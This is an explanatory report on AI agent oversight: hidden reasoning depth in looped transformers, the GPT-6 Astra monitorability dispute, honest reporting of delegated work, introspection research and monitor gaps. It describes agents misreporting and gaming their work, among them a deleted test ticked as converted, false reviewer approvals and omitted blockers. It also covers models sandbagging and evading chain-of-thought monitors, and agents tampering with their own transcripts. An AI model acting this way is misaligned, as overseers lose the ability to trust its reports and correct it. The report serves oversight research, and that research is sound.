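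For now, whoever runs the model mostly decides whether agents exchange caches. Joining caches requires access to the model's internals, and only the provider has that access when the model is rented. The provider could in principle let agents exchange caches inside its own service while the customer sees only the output text. A customer who wants a readable record of those exchanges would have to ask for it in the contract.

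## Reasoning hidden inside the model itself

Even an agent that works alone and keeps all its records as text does part of its work in a form nobody reads. The model does billions of calculations between one token and the next, and only their result appears in the text. Most language models have a firm limit on how much step-by-step reasoning they can do between tokens. That limit depends on the model's design, and in September 2026 researchers began publicly debating whether a new OpenAI model had loosened it.

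### Why long reasoning passes through text

A transformer passes each token up through a stack of layers. Each layer can also use the keys and values it stored for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move up the stack, or across from an earlier token to a later one, but never back down. In a model with 60 layers, a result from layer 60 can reach layer 1 only if the model writes it out as a token and reads that token back in. This is why Korbak and colleagues argue that models have to write out their reasoning on hard enough tasks.

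Suppose a task takes 200 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and each step uses at least one layer. A model with 60 layers can do at most 60 steps before it has to write something, so it must write at least three intermediate results. In practice a step may need many layers, in which case the model would have to write far more often. The model can do steps in parallel if they don't depend on each other. To add up 400 prices, for example, it can add them in pairs, then add those totals in pairs, and so on, finishing in nine rounds.

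The limit therefore applies only to long chains of reasoning. Any model could make a simple bad decision, such as skipping one refund test, in the computation between two tokens.

### Measuring hidden depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, calculate it as follows:

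1. Describe the system as a circuit, a network of simple operations that each combine at most two numbers.
2. Mark the points that people can read, which are normally the tokens.
3. Find the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count only once.

Strictly, the depth is the smallest answer that any circuit of reasonable size would give for the same function. Nobody can search all possible circuits, but any one of them gives an upper bound. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is

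11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens).

At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 11,662 operations. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 more, so writing more doesn't allow much deeper hidden reasoning in an ordinary transformer, though it can in other designs.

| Design | How hidden depth grows |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | With the number of layers, and very slowly with the length of the text |
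| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next | With the number of layers plus the number of tokens |
| Model that feeds its internal state back in instead of writing out its reasoning | The depth of one pass times the number of hidden steps |
| Model with a lasting memory of internal states that it can read and rewrite | With no limit set by the model's size or the length of the text |

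The result depends heavily on what counts as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to the user's judgement. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, has proposed counting output as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text, code or other material that people understand. The rule also requires that developers don't add new symbols with no human meaning, or retrain the model to use words as a code for its internal states. The rule is lenient, because a chain of thought that becomes garbled during training still counts as readable. Redwood chose it so that a developer could work out the depth before training a model.

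For a standard transformer, Redwood's measure is roughly

layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ length + 17),

where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, length is the number of tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Redwood lets a single operation do more than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, so its numbers are lower. For Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model from the same family, Redwood's bound is 1,954 and theirs is 4,490. A depth figure therefore means little without the method behind it.

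Redwood applies the measure to whole systems of agents as well as to single models. Summaries, memories and messages written in text add no hidden depth, but a chain of internal states adds to it, including a chain that runs through caches passed between agents. The encrypted item that Codex receives after compaction adds no hidden depth if it holds text, but if it holds internal states, the depth can grow with every compaction.

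### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth makes a model deeper without adding layers. The model runs a block of layers several times before it produces the next token, feeding the block's output back in as its input. Models that do this are also called looped transformers. Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice, so each token passes through 44.

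Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them four times. The other 40 run once, so the depth per token is

40 + (20 × 4) = 120 layers.

The model still stores weights for only 60 layers, which saves memory, but it does as much computing as a 120-layer model. By Redwood's formula, its hidden depth doubles from 5,160 to 10,320.

A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it may need to write less because it can do more computation before each token. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post published just before Astra's release, there is no obvious reason why a looped model should be harder to monitor than another model with the same total depth. But the number of loops may be easy to change later. Huginn, a research model, can run up to 64 loops when in use. With 64 loops, the 60-layer model in the example would have a depth of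 1,320 layers per token.

### If the loops share a cache

Counting loops per token may not be enough. In the example, the looped block makes four passes for each token, and each pass normally has its own part of the KV cache. The first pass for a new token reads what the first pass stored for earlier tokens, the second reads what the second stored, and so on. Information still moves only up through the layers or across to later tokens, as in an ordinary model with 120 layers, so the depth stays at 120 however long the response is.

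Suppose instead that the passes share one cache, and the fourth pass overwrites what the first one stored. The first pass for the next token can then read results from the previous token's fourth pass, so information can return to earlier layers without going through text. Each new token could extend the hidden chain by three passes, or 60 layers. After 1,000 tokens, the longest chain would be about 60,000 layers, even though no token had gone through more than 120. The model would still have to write tokens to extend its reasoning, but the reasoning wouldn't have to appear in them.

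This depends on how the cache works. If later passes only reuse what the first pass stored, there is no path from later passes back to earlier ones. Even where the path exists, the model would have to learn to use it, so a long chain is only an upper limit on what the model could do. Huginn's designers describe a version in which passes overwrite one another's entries to save memory. Nanbeige's developers also tried sharing the cache between passes, but Raschka reports that the model did worse, and they released the version with separate caches.

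The definition from Brown-Cohen and colleagues would reveal the problem because it is based on the length of the longest hidden path, wherever that path runs. A developer who reports only the depth per token could miss the problem.

### The dispute over Astra

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*).

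Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues also said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki agreed that monitoring chains of thought was fragile and becoming less reliable, but said the reasons didn't depend on changes in architecture.

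Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research were more worried about what might come next. Shlegeris was among those who feared that OpenAI had started a race towards increasingly recurrent models. Greenblatt welcomed the information about depth but pointed out that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether that was possible, whether Astra could already do an unusual amount of reasoning without writing it down, and whether its design would make far greater depth natural in later models.

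In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to interfere with their own transcripts. Greenblatt cited the incident in arguing that agents with more hidden reasoning would find it much easier to construct a convincing false record.

Pachocki's figure is reassuring about Astra's current depth, but it is less precise than it sounds. OpenAI hasn't published the depth of GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Redwood Research thinks the models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100 and Astra's predecessor 70, Astra could have a depth of 200, almost three times its predecessor's, and still be within Pachocki's limit. He also didn't say whether he measured depth per token or over a whole response, which would matter if Astra's loops shared a cache.

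### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can judge Astra from its chain of thought. Most of its comparisons are with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

OpenAI ran one set of tests without encouraging the models to hide anything. A monitor had to judge whether a model had done something specific, such as change its answer because of a hint. The monitor saw the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything together. Its score combined how often it caught the behaviour and how often it cleared a model that hadn't done it.

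The monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it was given only the chain of thought, and it generally scored lower on Astra when given the full record too. It scored higher on Astra when given only the actions, partly because in one test Astra broke a rule as often as Sol did but hid it less skilfully.

The main cause of the gap was that Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which were sometimes empty and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, most of the gap disappeared. It remained in two tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions in which the prompt included a patient's opinion. There, Astra gave plausible independent reasons for answers that a change to the prompt had influenced.

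The monitor in these tests was GPT-5.6 Sol itself. A model may find its own reasoning easier to interpret than another model's, so this choice could have made Astra look somewhat worse, but it can't explain the empty chains of thought.

Other tests measured what Astra could do when told to. The table includes two results from AISI, which tested Astra before its release.

| Test | Conditions | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
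| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters | OpenAI's test on question-answering tasks, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% | 16.1% |
| The same ability | AISI's own test | 93% | 48% |
| Length of maths problem the model solves half the time without writing any reasoning | AISI's test on competition problems | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
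| Share of deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the chain of thought | OpenAI told the model to underperform and avoid detection on a multiple-choice test | Below 11% | Nearly 100% |

The first two rows matter because a model that can control how its reasoning looks may be able to keep incriminating parts out of it. The minutes in the third row measure difficulty by how long such problems take people, not the model. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its score. AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

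The last row shows what Astra can do when instructed, which differs from what it tends to do. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was monitored but didn't ask it to avoid detection, the monitor did about as well as when Astra didn't know. But in a separate test of attacks on an off-limits service, mentioning the monitor was enough to make Astra write less and escape a monitor that read only its reasoning. A monitor that also read its actions caught every successful attack.

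Some results were better for oversight. OpenAI asked Astra to work secretly, during a coding task, on maths problems that it normally needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor with the full record always detected the secret work. Astra still seems to need to write down reasoning of that length.

Outsiders can see less of Astra's reasoning than OpenAI can. During AISI's tests, the service that summarizes this reasoning for customers left out up to 80% of the summaries on long simulated cyber tasks. If the payments shop ran its agent on Astra, similar omissions could leave it with little to inspect beyond the agent's actions.

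### Whether recurrence caused the decline

OpenAI hasn't published Astra's architecture, so it's unclear whether the reported loops caused the measured decline. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but notes that this is unconfirmed and that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with more ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests three or four loops, but that figure is a guess based on Pachocki's limit.

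Raschka's simpler explanation for Astra's shorter reasoning is that more capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need fewer words. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80% more tokens for similar performance, and nobody takes this as a sign that Sol is hiding something. He may be right, but monitors still lose evidence when a model writes less.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It found that this control grew especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The architecture presumably stayed the same throughout that stage, so training must have played a part. OpenAI told Axios that it hadn't intended the model to write out its reasoning less often (*AI models are becoming unknowable*,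 2026).

But OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only Astra's control over its chain of thought, not its ability to solve harder problems without writing anything, which extra depth would be most likely to improve. OpenAI found that the two abilities rose together and is still investigating why. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause but doesn't claim to have shown this.

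The same post on Astra's architecture cites research suggesting that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of problem it can solve without written reasoning. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes takes 3.1 doublings, so by a rough calculation Astra would need 1.3^3.1, or about 2.3 times, as many layers as Sol, which is plausible under Pachocki's limit.

The calculation is weak evidence, though. The author, who worked on that research, isn't confident in the exact figure and expects repeating layers to help less than adding new ones. Better training could also have produced the whole improvement with no extra depth. OpenAI could learn much more by comparing two models trained the same way, one with loops and one without. If Astra does have loops, OpenAI could also run it with fewer and see how much worse its unwritten reasoning gets.

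### Disclosing or capping hidden depth

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what AI companies could disclose. Companies would regularly publish the approximate hidden depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and an outside evaluator would verify the figures. They would also test how well monitors can follow those models, ideally by trying to train a model to keep its reasoning out of its chain of thought, and let outside experts review the results. Each company would also publish a policy on which designs it considers risky and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

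Redwood includes prototypes because a company can drop a risky design more easily before it has built a product around it. For Greenblatt's dial, Redwood suggests tracking both the greatest depth a company uses in practice and the greatest at which the model would readily work well.

An obvious objection is trade secrecy, since a sudden jump in depth would tell competitors that a company had changed its design, and perhaps how. Redwood accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest outweighs this. Under the proposal, a company could also limit what it reveals by reporting its depth as a multiple of a public model's. An evaluator could check the figure without seeing the architecture, by interviewing staff, with a channel for whistleblowers. The drawback is that the evaluator would then depend on the staff's honesty.

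A cap would go further than disclosure, but Redwood doesn't propose a number. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes two very different views of where to set one. The researcher Fabien Roger suggests that a model relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing through words. By his count, GPT-3 performs about 400 for each token, so it could loop 250 times and stay within that limit. Geoffrey Irving, another researcher, objects that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. He calls a bound in the hundreds "a fake bound", apparently meaning hundreds of layers.

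Depth can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, scores unusually high on Redwood's version of the measure because it repeats small calculations that involve only 16 numbers at a time and use nothing the model has learned. These add 12,200 operations to its depth but couldn't support any dangerous reasoning. Redwood acknowledges this flaw and would allow exceptions. The measure also misses other risks, such as many agents exchanging internal states at once, which can hide a huge amount of computing without a very long chain. To catch this, Redwood suggests tracking the total computing between readable points.

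How much developers would lose under a cap on depth depends on how useful looping is. Kahn reports that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a more careful comparison from September 2026, which kept computing per token, memory and total size about equal and found savings of 6.8% to 18% in training. A cap wouldn't rule out all of these savings, since a developer could run 30 layers twice in place of 60 different ones. The loss would be large if much deeper models turned out to be much better. Results so far are mixed, and Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved their model too little to be worth adding.

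A company that accepted a cap alone might lose customers to competitors that didn't. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with detailed technical specifications. The industry already has a general recommendation from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found. The Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) advised developers to prefer, all else equal, designs that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until other methods give similar insight. This advice doesn't cover the difficult case, in which the less readable design is also cheaper or more capable.

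OpenAI has promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models remain aligned, though it hasn't published the limit. Monitorability is closer than depth to what overseers care about, but a company can measure it only after it has paid to train the model.

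## What an agent can truthfully report about work it did not see

A developer who can't follow an agent's hidden reasoning and hasn't opened its subagents' logs will usually rely on the agent's account of the job. The value of that account depends on how the agent got each piece of information in it.

### Four grounds for a statement

An agent can have four grounds for a statement about its work: it observed the event, read about it in a record, received a report of it from another component, or inferred it from something else. Observations, records and reports all reach the agent as text in its context, so the first three grounds differ in what happened between the event and the text.

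| Ground | How the agent might come to report "all tests pass" | How the statement might still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | It ran the test program, and the output is in its context | It ran the wrong tests or misread the output |
| Read in a record | It opened a saved log or a summary of earlier work | The code has changed since then |
| Told by another component | A subagent replied that all tests pass | The subagent skipped some tests or made a mistake |
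| Inferred | The tests passed earlier, and it has changed only a comment since | The change had an effect it didn't expect |

Direct observation is usually the best basis for a claim, but an agent can misread a long test output, and a specialist's report on a licence may be more reliable than the agent's own reading of it. A claim can also depend on both a report and a record of that report. If an agent is told that a subagent passed the tests and writes this in Monday's summary, a mistake in either the original report or the summary could make the agent's claim wrong on Tuesday.

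Whichever row applies, a developer who reads "all tests pass" will probably assume that the agent ran the tests and saw the results.

### The payments report with its grounds stated

In the payments example, the main agent reported "all tests pass, licences clear". With the grounds stated, the report might read:

> Today I changed two files, and both edits saved without errors. According to my summary of Monday's work, the refund code is finished, but I no longer have the details. A subagent told me that all tests pass. I haven't seen the test output, so I don't know whether it skipped any tests or needed more than one run. The other company's agent told me that the licences are clear. I sent it component names without version numbers, and I don't know which licence texts it read. I infer from this that the shop can switch to the new library, but I haven't tried a payment.

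When a subagent reports that all tests pass, the main agent can truthfully say, "A subagent told me that all tests pass," because the message is in its context. That statement would be true even if three tests were still failing. If the main agent instead says, "All tests pass," it is making a claim about code it hasn't checked.

The agent needs no unusual self-knowledge to write the longer version, because it can see that the claim about the tests came from a subagent and that its context contains no test output. But it can report the basis for a claim only if its context still records it. If Monday's summary had contained only the words "licences clear", the agent couldn't tell on Tuesday whether it had read the licences itself or asked someone else.

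A developer who received twenty of the longer reports a day would start to skim them. A shorter report keeps most of the benefit in a single line, such as "subagent reports all tests pass, output not checked; supplier reports licences clear, versions not specified".

### Lies, unsupported claims, omissions and repeated errors

If the agent reports "all tests pass" and the developer later finds a problem, what went wrong depends on what the agent had in its context when it wrote that.

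If the subagent had replied that three tests were failing, and the main agent understood this, then its report was a lie. The honesty test MASK applies a similar standard. It establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief when a user or a standing instruction pushes it to.

If the main agent had never received a reply about the tests, its report was unsupported, even if the tests did pass. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, again one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a test of an extreme case. Anthropic gave models 500 prompts that asked them to run code, read a file or query a database, but gave them no tool for doing so. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result in 87% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 95%. Anthropic had originally chosen prompts on which an older model invented results, so everyday rates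 of invention are probably lower. But the card also lists real examples among Mythos 5's shortcomings as a researcher, including one in which it reported that it had tested some work end to end when it hadn't.

A report can omit something important even if every statement in it is true. The subagent might have replied that three tests failed at first and passed after it changed a setting. If the agent told the developer only that all tests pass, that would be accurate, but the developer would have wanted to know about the setting.

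The remaining possibility is that the subagent wrongly reported success and the main agent repeated the error honestly. The main agent may still deserve some criticism for presenting the claim as its own finding, but it had no evidence that the claim was false.

A reviewer could discover a lie, an unsupported claim or an omission by comparing the report with the main agent's trace. If the main agent honestly repeats a subagent's error, its trace looks the same as it would if the report were correct, so the reviewer would also need the subagent's trace. Training the main agent to be more honest wouldn't prevent it from unknowingly repeating a subagent's mistake or lie.

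It can be hard to tell whether an agent ignored a problem or missed it, for example when it accepts a subagent's claim to have run 400 tests in two seconds. Anthropic sees no clear line between the two, but thinks that ignoring the problem becomes the more likely explanation as models get better at spotting errors. It therefore treats such failures as possible signs of misalignment.

### How often coding agents misreport their work

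In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for misleading reports in about 8,600 real coding sessions. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from the use of coding agents at Transluce, the AI research organisation where Zhang works.

The study measured two behaviours. *Overselling success* means making overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work, such as declaring an unfinished task done. *Monitor evasion* means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. A language model used a detailed rubric to judge whether each transcript showed the behaviour, whether that decision was a close one, and whether the case was severe. To count as severe, a case had to be blatant and persistent, show evidence of malicious intent, or have serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight into live use. Claude Fable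 drafted the rubrics from descriptions and annotated examples, and the researchers checked and rewrote them by hand, taking particular care to avoid false positives among the severe cases.

| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The study's headline figure of about 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both collections, each rate is about 1.1%. The collections may differ in users, tasks and models, and it isn't clear which explains the gap. Zhang also warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different set of sessions.

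In one case of overselling, a user asked an agent to update a set of integration tests. The agent couldn't convert one of them, so it deleted that test. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but put a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted" in its final summary, so a user who read only the summary would not have known that a test was missing.

Most of this evidence concerns agents misreporting their own work, so it is only indirectly relevant to delegation. The exceptions are cases in which agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. Here the agent misrepresents what another agent told it, as if the shop's agent had written "licences clear" without an answer from the other company. Zhang doesn't count these false approvals separately, so their share of the severe cases is unknown. They should be among the easier false reports to catch, because a harness that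 keeps the review agent's reply can compare it with the claim.

Anthropic's *code summary honesty* test measures omissions more directly. Anthropic gave a model the transcript of a coding job with a clear failure, such as a failing test, a missing feature or an unapproved design decision, and asked for a summary. Some requests included encouragement such as "Looks like you did a great job!" Anthropic counted the model as dishonest if it didn't volunteer the failure.

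Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than the other Claude models tested. The transcripts made dishonesty unusually tempting because Anthropic had picked jobs in which the model that did the work misled the user at the end. They were also shorter than real transcripts with similar failures. Anthropic therefore expects the ranking of models to carry over to real use, but doesn't claim that the rates will.

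The model in this test summarises work that an earlier model did, a little like a main agent describing a subagent's job. But the test model has the whole transcript in its context, including the failure, whereas a main agent would have only a short reply. The test therefore shows whether a model will report, unprompted, a failure it already knows about.

A related Anthropic test shows how mild an omission can be. A model had to add a median to code that already calculated users' average age. Two of the 42 records had no age, and the existing code counted the missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 fixed the problem and reported the change. Mythos 5 left the zeros in and called them a "convention", though it told the user that they lowered both the average and the median. Both reports were honest, but a hurried reader would be more likely to notice the problem from Opus 4.8's report.

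OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls one of its tests in this area "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that the models can report obstacles when the harness includes instructions to do so.

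*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's summary, which describes the models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". "Known" means that the models had the information and left it out. As described, the tests concern obstacles in an agent's own work, so they are relevant to delegation but don't measure it. If a subagent left out a missing file in the same way, the main agent would not know about it and could not report it. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it might leave out more in ordinary use than these results suggest.

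### Combining several honest reports

A main agent can also be wrong quite often when no one is dishonest. Suppose the shop's agent divides the job among five subagents, each of which reports its part correctly 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reports are correct is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

A main agent that repeats all five reports will pass on at least one error in about 23% of jobs. If it sums them up as "everything works", the developer may assume that the summary is as reliable as each report.

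Errors often have a common cause, however. All five subagents might work from the same out-of-date copy of the code, or from the same garbled brief, as happened in some of the failed runs described earlier. Suppose a shared cause makes all five reports wrong in 3% of jobs, and the remaining errors are independent and rare enough that each report is still correct 95% of the time. The chance that all five are correct is then

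0.97 × (0.95 / 0.97)⁵ ≈ 0.87.

If the errors always occurred together, the figure would be 95%. It cannot fall below 75%, because five risks of 5% add up to 25%.

Shared errors therefore make the combined report right more often, but they make agreement between subagents much less reassuring. If errors were independent, all five reports would be wrong in about 1 in 3 million jobs. With the shared cause, all five are wrong in 3 in 100.

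The difference matters most when subagents are supposed to check one another. Suppose all five answer the same yes-or-no question and the main agent goes with the majority. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in about 0.12% of jobs, but with the shared cause it would be wrong in 3%, about 26 times as often. The main agent can't tell from five matching replies whether they share a mistake, but it can report whether it gave all five the same brief and the same copy of the code.

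### Whether models can detect their own internal states

An agent's report might also describe what happened inside the model, such as whether it doubted a subagent's reply. Researchers call this introspection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses the word for a report about internal states that depends causally on those states and that an outsider couldn't produce without special access to the model.

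*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria that the researcher Lindsey proposed for deciding whether a model's report about its own state is introspective. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. The model must not have worked out the answer by reading its own earlier output. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the state, rather than from a direct translation of the state into words. An agent that rereads its chain of thought and writes "I was unsure about the refund tests" may be right, but by these criteria it isn't introspecting.

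To test for introspection, researchers need to know what is in the model's internal state, so they put something there themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activations. Lindsey added the pattern of numbers that stands for a particular concept in some trials and added nothing in control trials. The model had to report whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

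Models sometimes got both answers right. In the most convincing cases, they reported the injection before the concept had affected any of their text, so they couldn't have inferred it from their own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. Even a correct answer could include made-up details. One model described the thought as "overly intense", which Lindsey suspects was an embellishment prompted by the question's wording.

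Training can raise the success rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa, who gave models a little extra training on the task. The models then detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts that hadn't appeared in the training, with no false alarms. The paper also describes two results that call for more caution. Vogel repeated the detection experiment on an open model and found that its tendency to answer yes or no depended largely on how the prompt framed the question. Lederman and Mahowald investigated whether an injection makes the input text look unusual to the model, which could let the model detect a change without examining its own state.

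Researchers also disagree about how much models can tell about an injected thought. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models and concluded that the models detect that something was injected but not what it was. When the models guessed, they tended to choose ordinary, pleasant things such as an apple. The paper compares this to Nisbett and Wilson's argument in psychology that people often explain their own behaviour with plausible guesses. *Latent Introspection*, by contrast, finds that under some prompts the models' responses do carry information about which concept was injected. It suggests that the injected pattern may remain in the model, where later processing reads it, which would not require any special ability to monitor internal states.

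*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* offers some of the most direct evidence about how models report on their own internal states. Its experiments changed a model's internal state at one position in a text but left the words alone, so the model couldn't find the change by reading. The study then identified components inside the model that influence whether it reports a change, and others that influence which position it names.

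Together these experiments give good evidence that some reports depend on internal states. But an injected concept is an artificial signal, and detecting one is very different from explaining a decision. None of the experiments tested whether an agent can correctly report why it believed a subagent. If models could do this reliably, an overseer might learn that an agent had noticed a contradiction and dismissed it, or had ignored a subagent's reply and relied on its own expectations. For now, an overseer would need to check any such report against other evidence. In Anthropic's interviews, Mythos 5 repeatedly asked for its self-reports to be checked this way.

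### Why introspection doesn't reach a subagent

Even with perfect introspection, the main agent would learn only about itself. For example, it could get the same reply from a subagent, "all tests pass", whether all 400 tests passed the first time or three failed until the subagent changed a setting.

If nothing else about the run reaches the main agent, its context is the same in both cases. A model computes its activations from its weights and context, so the activations are the same too. The main agent therefore couldn't tell the two cases apart even with complete knowledge of its own activations. This is another instance of the data-processing inequality.

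The main agent could learn more by reading the subagent's log or observing the changed setting, but neither would be introspection. Even if both agents run on the same model, the main agent can't introspect on the subagent's work, because each run has its own activations.

Latent communication is a partial exception. If the subagent passes its KV cache to the main agent, the main agent computes with some of the subagent's internal state. Introspection might then help the main agent describe that state, but only the part that was in the cache.

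An agent cannot inspect an outside tool either. A database has no internal states of this kind to report. The licence-checking agent might be able to introspect, but the shop would receive its account as one more message from another company.

The same limit applies to an agent's own earlier work. After compaction, the model no longer has the activations from Monday's work. If the developer asks why it abandoned an earlier version of the refund code, it can only answer from the summary or guess.

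### Training models to admit faults

A developer can train a model to admit more of what it knows. In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a method they called confessions, in which the model gives its answer and then writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards that account only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault carries no penalty. The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking this way and found that when it had lied or left out a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

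Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has more recent evidence, though from a test of finished models rather than a training experiment. Anthropic set problems on its own internal systems and made it easy for the answers to leak. Claude models that had seen leaked information admitted it in the vast majority of cases when asked directly in a follow-up message.

They disclosed less in their first reports. Without standing instructions to report leaks, only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 ever mentioned that the answers were exposed. Even with such instructions, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of episodes. When the instructions described using leaked information as "cheating", all the Claude models became less likely to mention it in their final explanations. A developer who warns an agent against misconduct might therefore get fewer admissions of it.

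The improvement in code summaries between earlier Claude models and Opus 4.8 also suggests that developers can reduce omissions, but Anthropic doesn't isolate what caused it. Progress hasn't been steady, since Mythos 5's code summaries were slightly worse than Opus 4.8's. When a prompt referred to something that wasn't there, such as a missing attachment, Mythos 5 avoided inventing an answer in 82% of cases, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic connects the lower rate to Mythos 5's greater readiness to attempt an answer, which also helped it get more factual questions right.

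None of this training can make an agent admit a fault it has no evidence of. In the earlier study of failed runs, an agent received evidence of the error in time in 60 of the 95 runs, so even perfectly candid agents could have warned the developer in at most 63% of them.

Training can still help in the remaining cases if it teaches agents to admit what they haven't checked. The shop's main agent may be unable to report that three tests failed, but it can report that it never saw the test output. That would show the developer where to look, even though it wouldn't reveal the failure. But the developer learns nothing from the warning if the agent attaches "not independently checked" to every report, including those about tests it ran itself.

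During training, it would be better for developers to grade an agent's report against what was in its context than against how the delegated work turned out. Suppose a subagent tells the main agent that all tests pass. The report "A subagent told me that all tests pass" should earn full marks even if the subagent was wrong, and "all tests pass" should lose some marks even if the subagent was right. If the developer instead penalises the main agent whenever the tests turn out to have failed, the agent may learn to add a vague caveat to everything or to confess to faults it has no reason to suspect, because it can't tell which of the subagent's reports are false.

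## What monitors miss when work is spread across components

A main agent can't report a failed test that it never saw, but a monitor might, because the business can give the monitor records that the main agent doesn't read. Monitors also miss problems, for three reasons. A *coverage gap* means that no monitor reads the component where the problem occurs. A *combination gap* means that monitors read every component but none looks at how the parts fit together. An *interpretation gap* means that a monitor has the whole record and still can't tell what it means.

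### Matching the remedy to the gap

| Gap | How it might arise at the shop | What would close it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | The monitor reads only the main agent's trace, so it never sees the subagent change a setting to make three tests pass | Running a monitor on the subagent as well |
| Combination | One subagent switches off a slow refund test, another changes how refunds are rounded, and another releases the code because all the tests pass | Having one monitor read the related steps together |
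| Interpretation | The monitor has every trace, but the subagent's reasoning gives no hint of why it changed the setting | A more capable monitor, other kinds of evidence, or a model that writes out more of its reasoning |

A business that misjudges which gap it has will waste money on the wrong fix. A cleverer model reading the main agent's trace still won't see the subagent's steps. If the shop ran a separate monitor on each of the three subagents in the refund example, the monitors would probably flag nothing, because each step is reasonable by itself.

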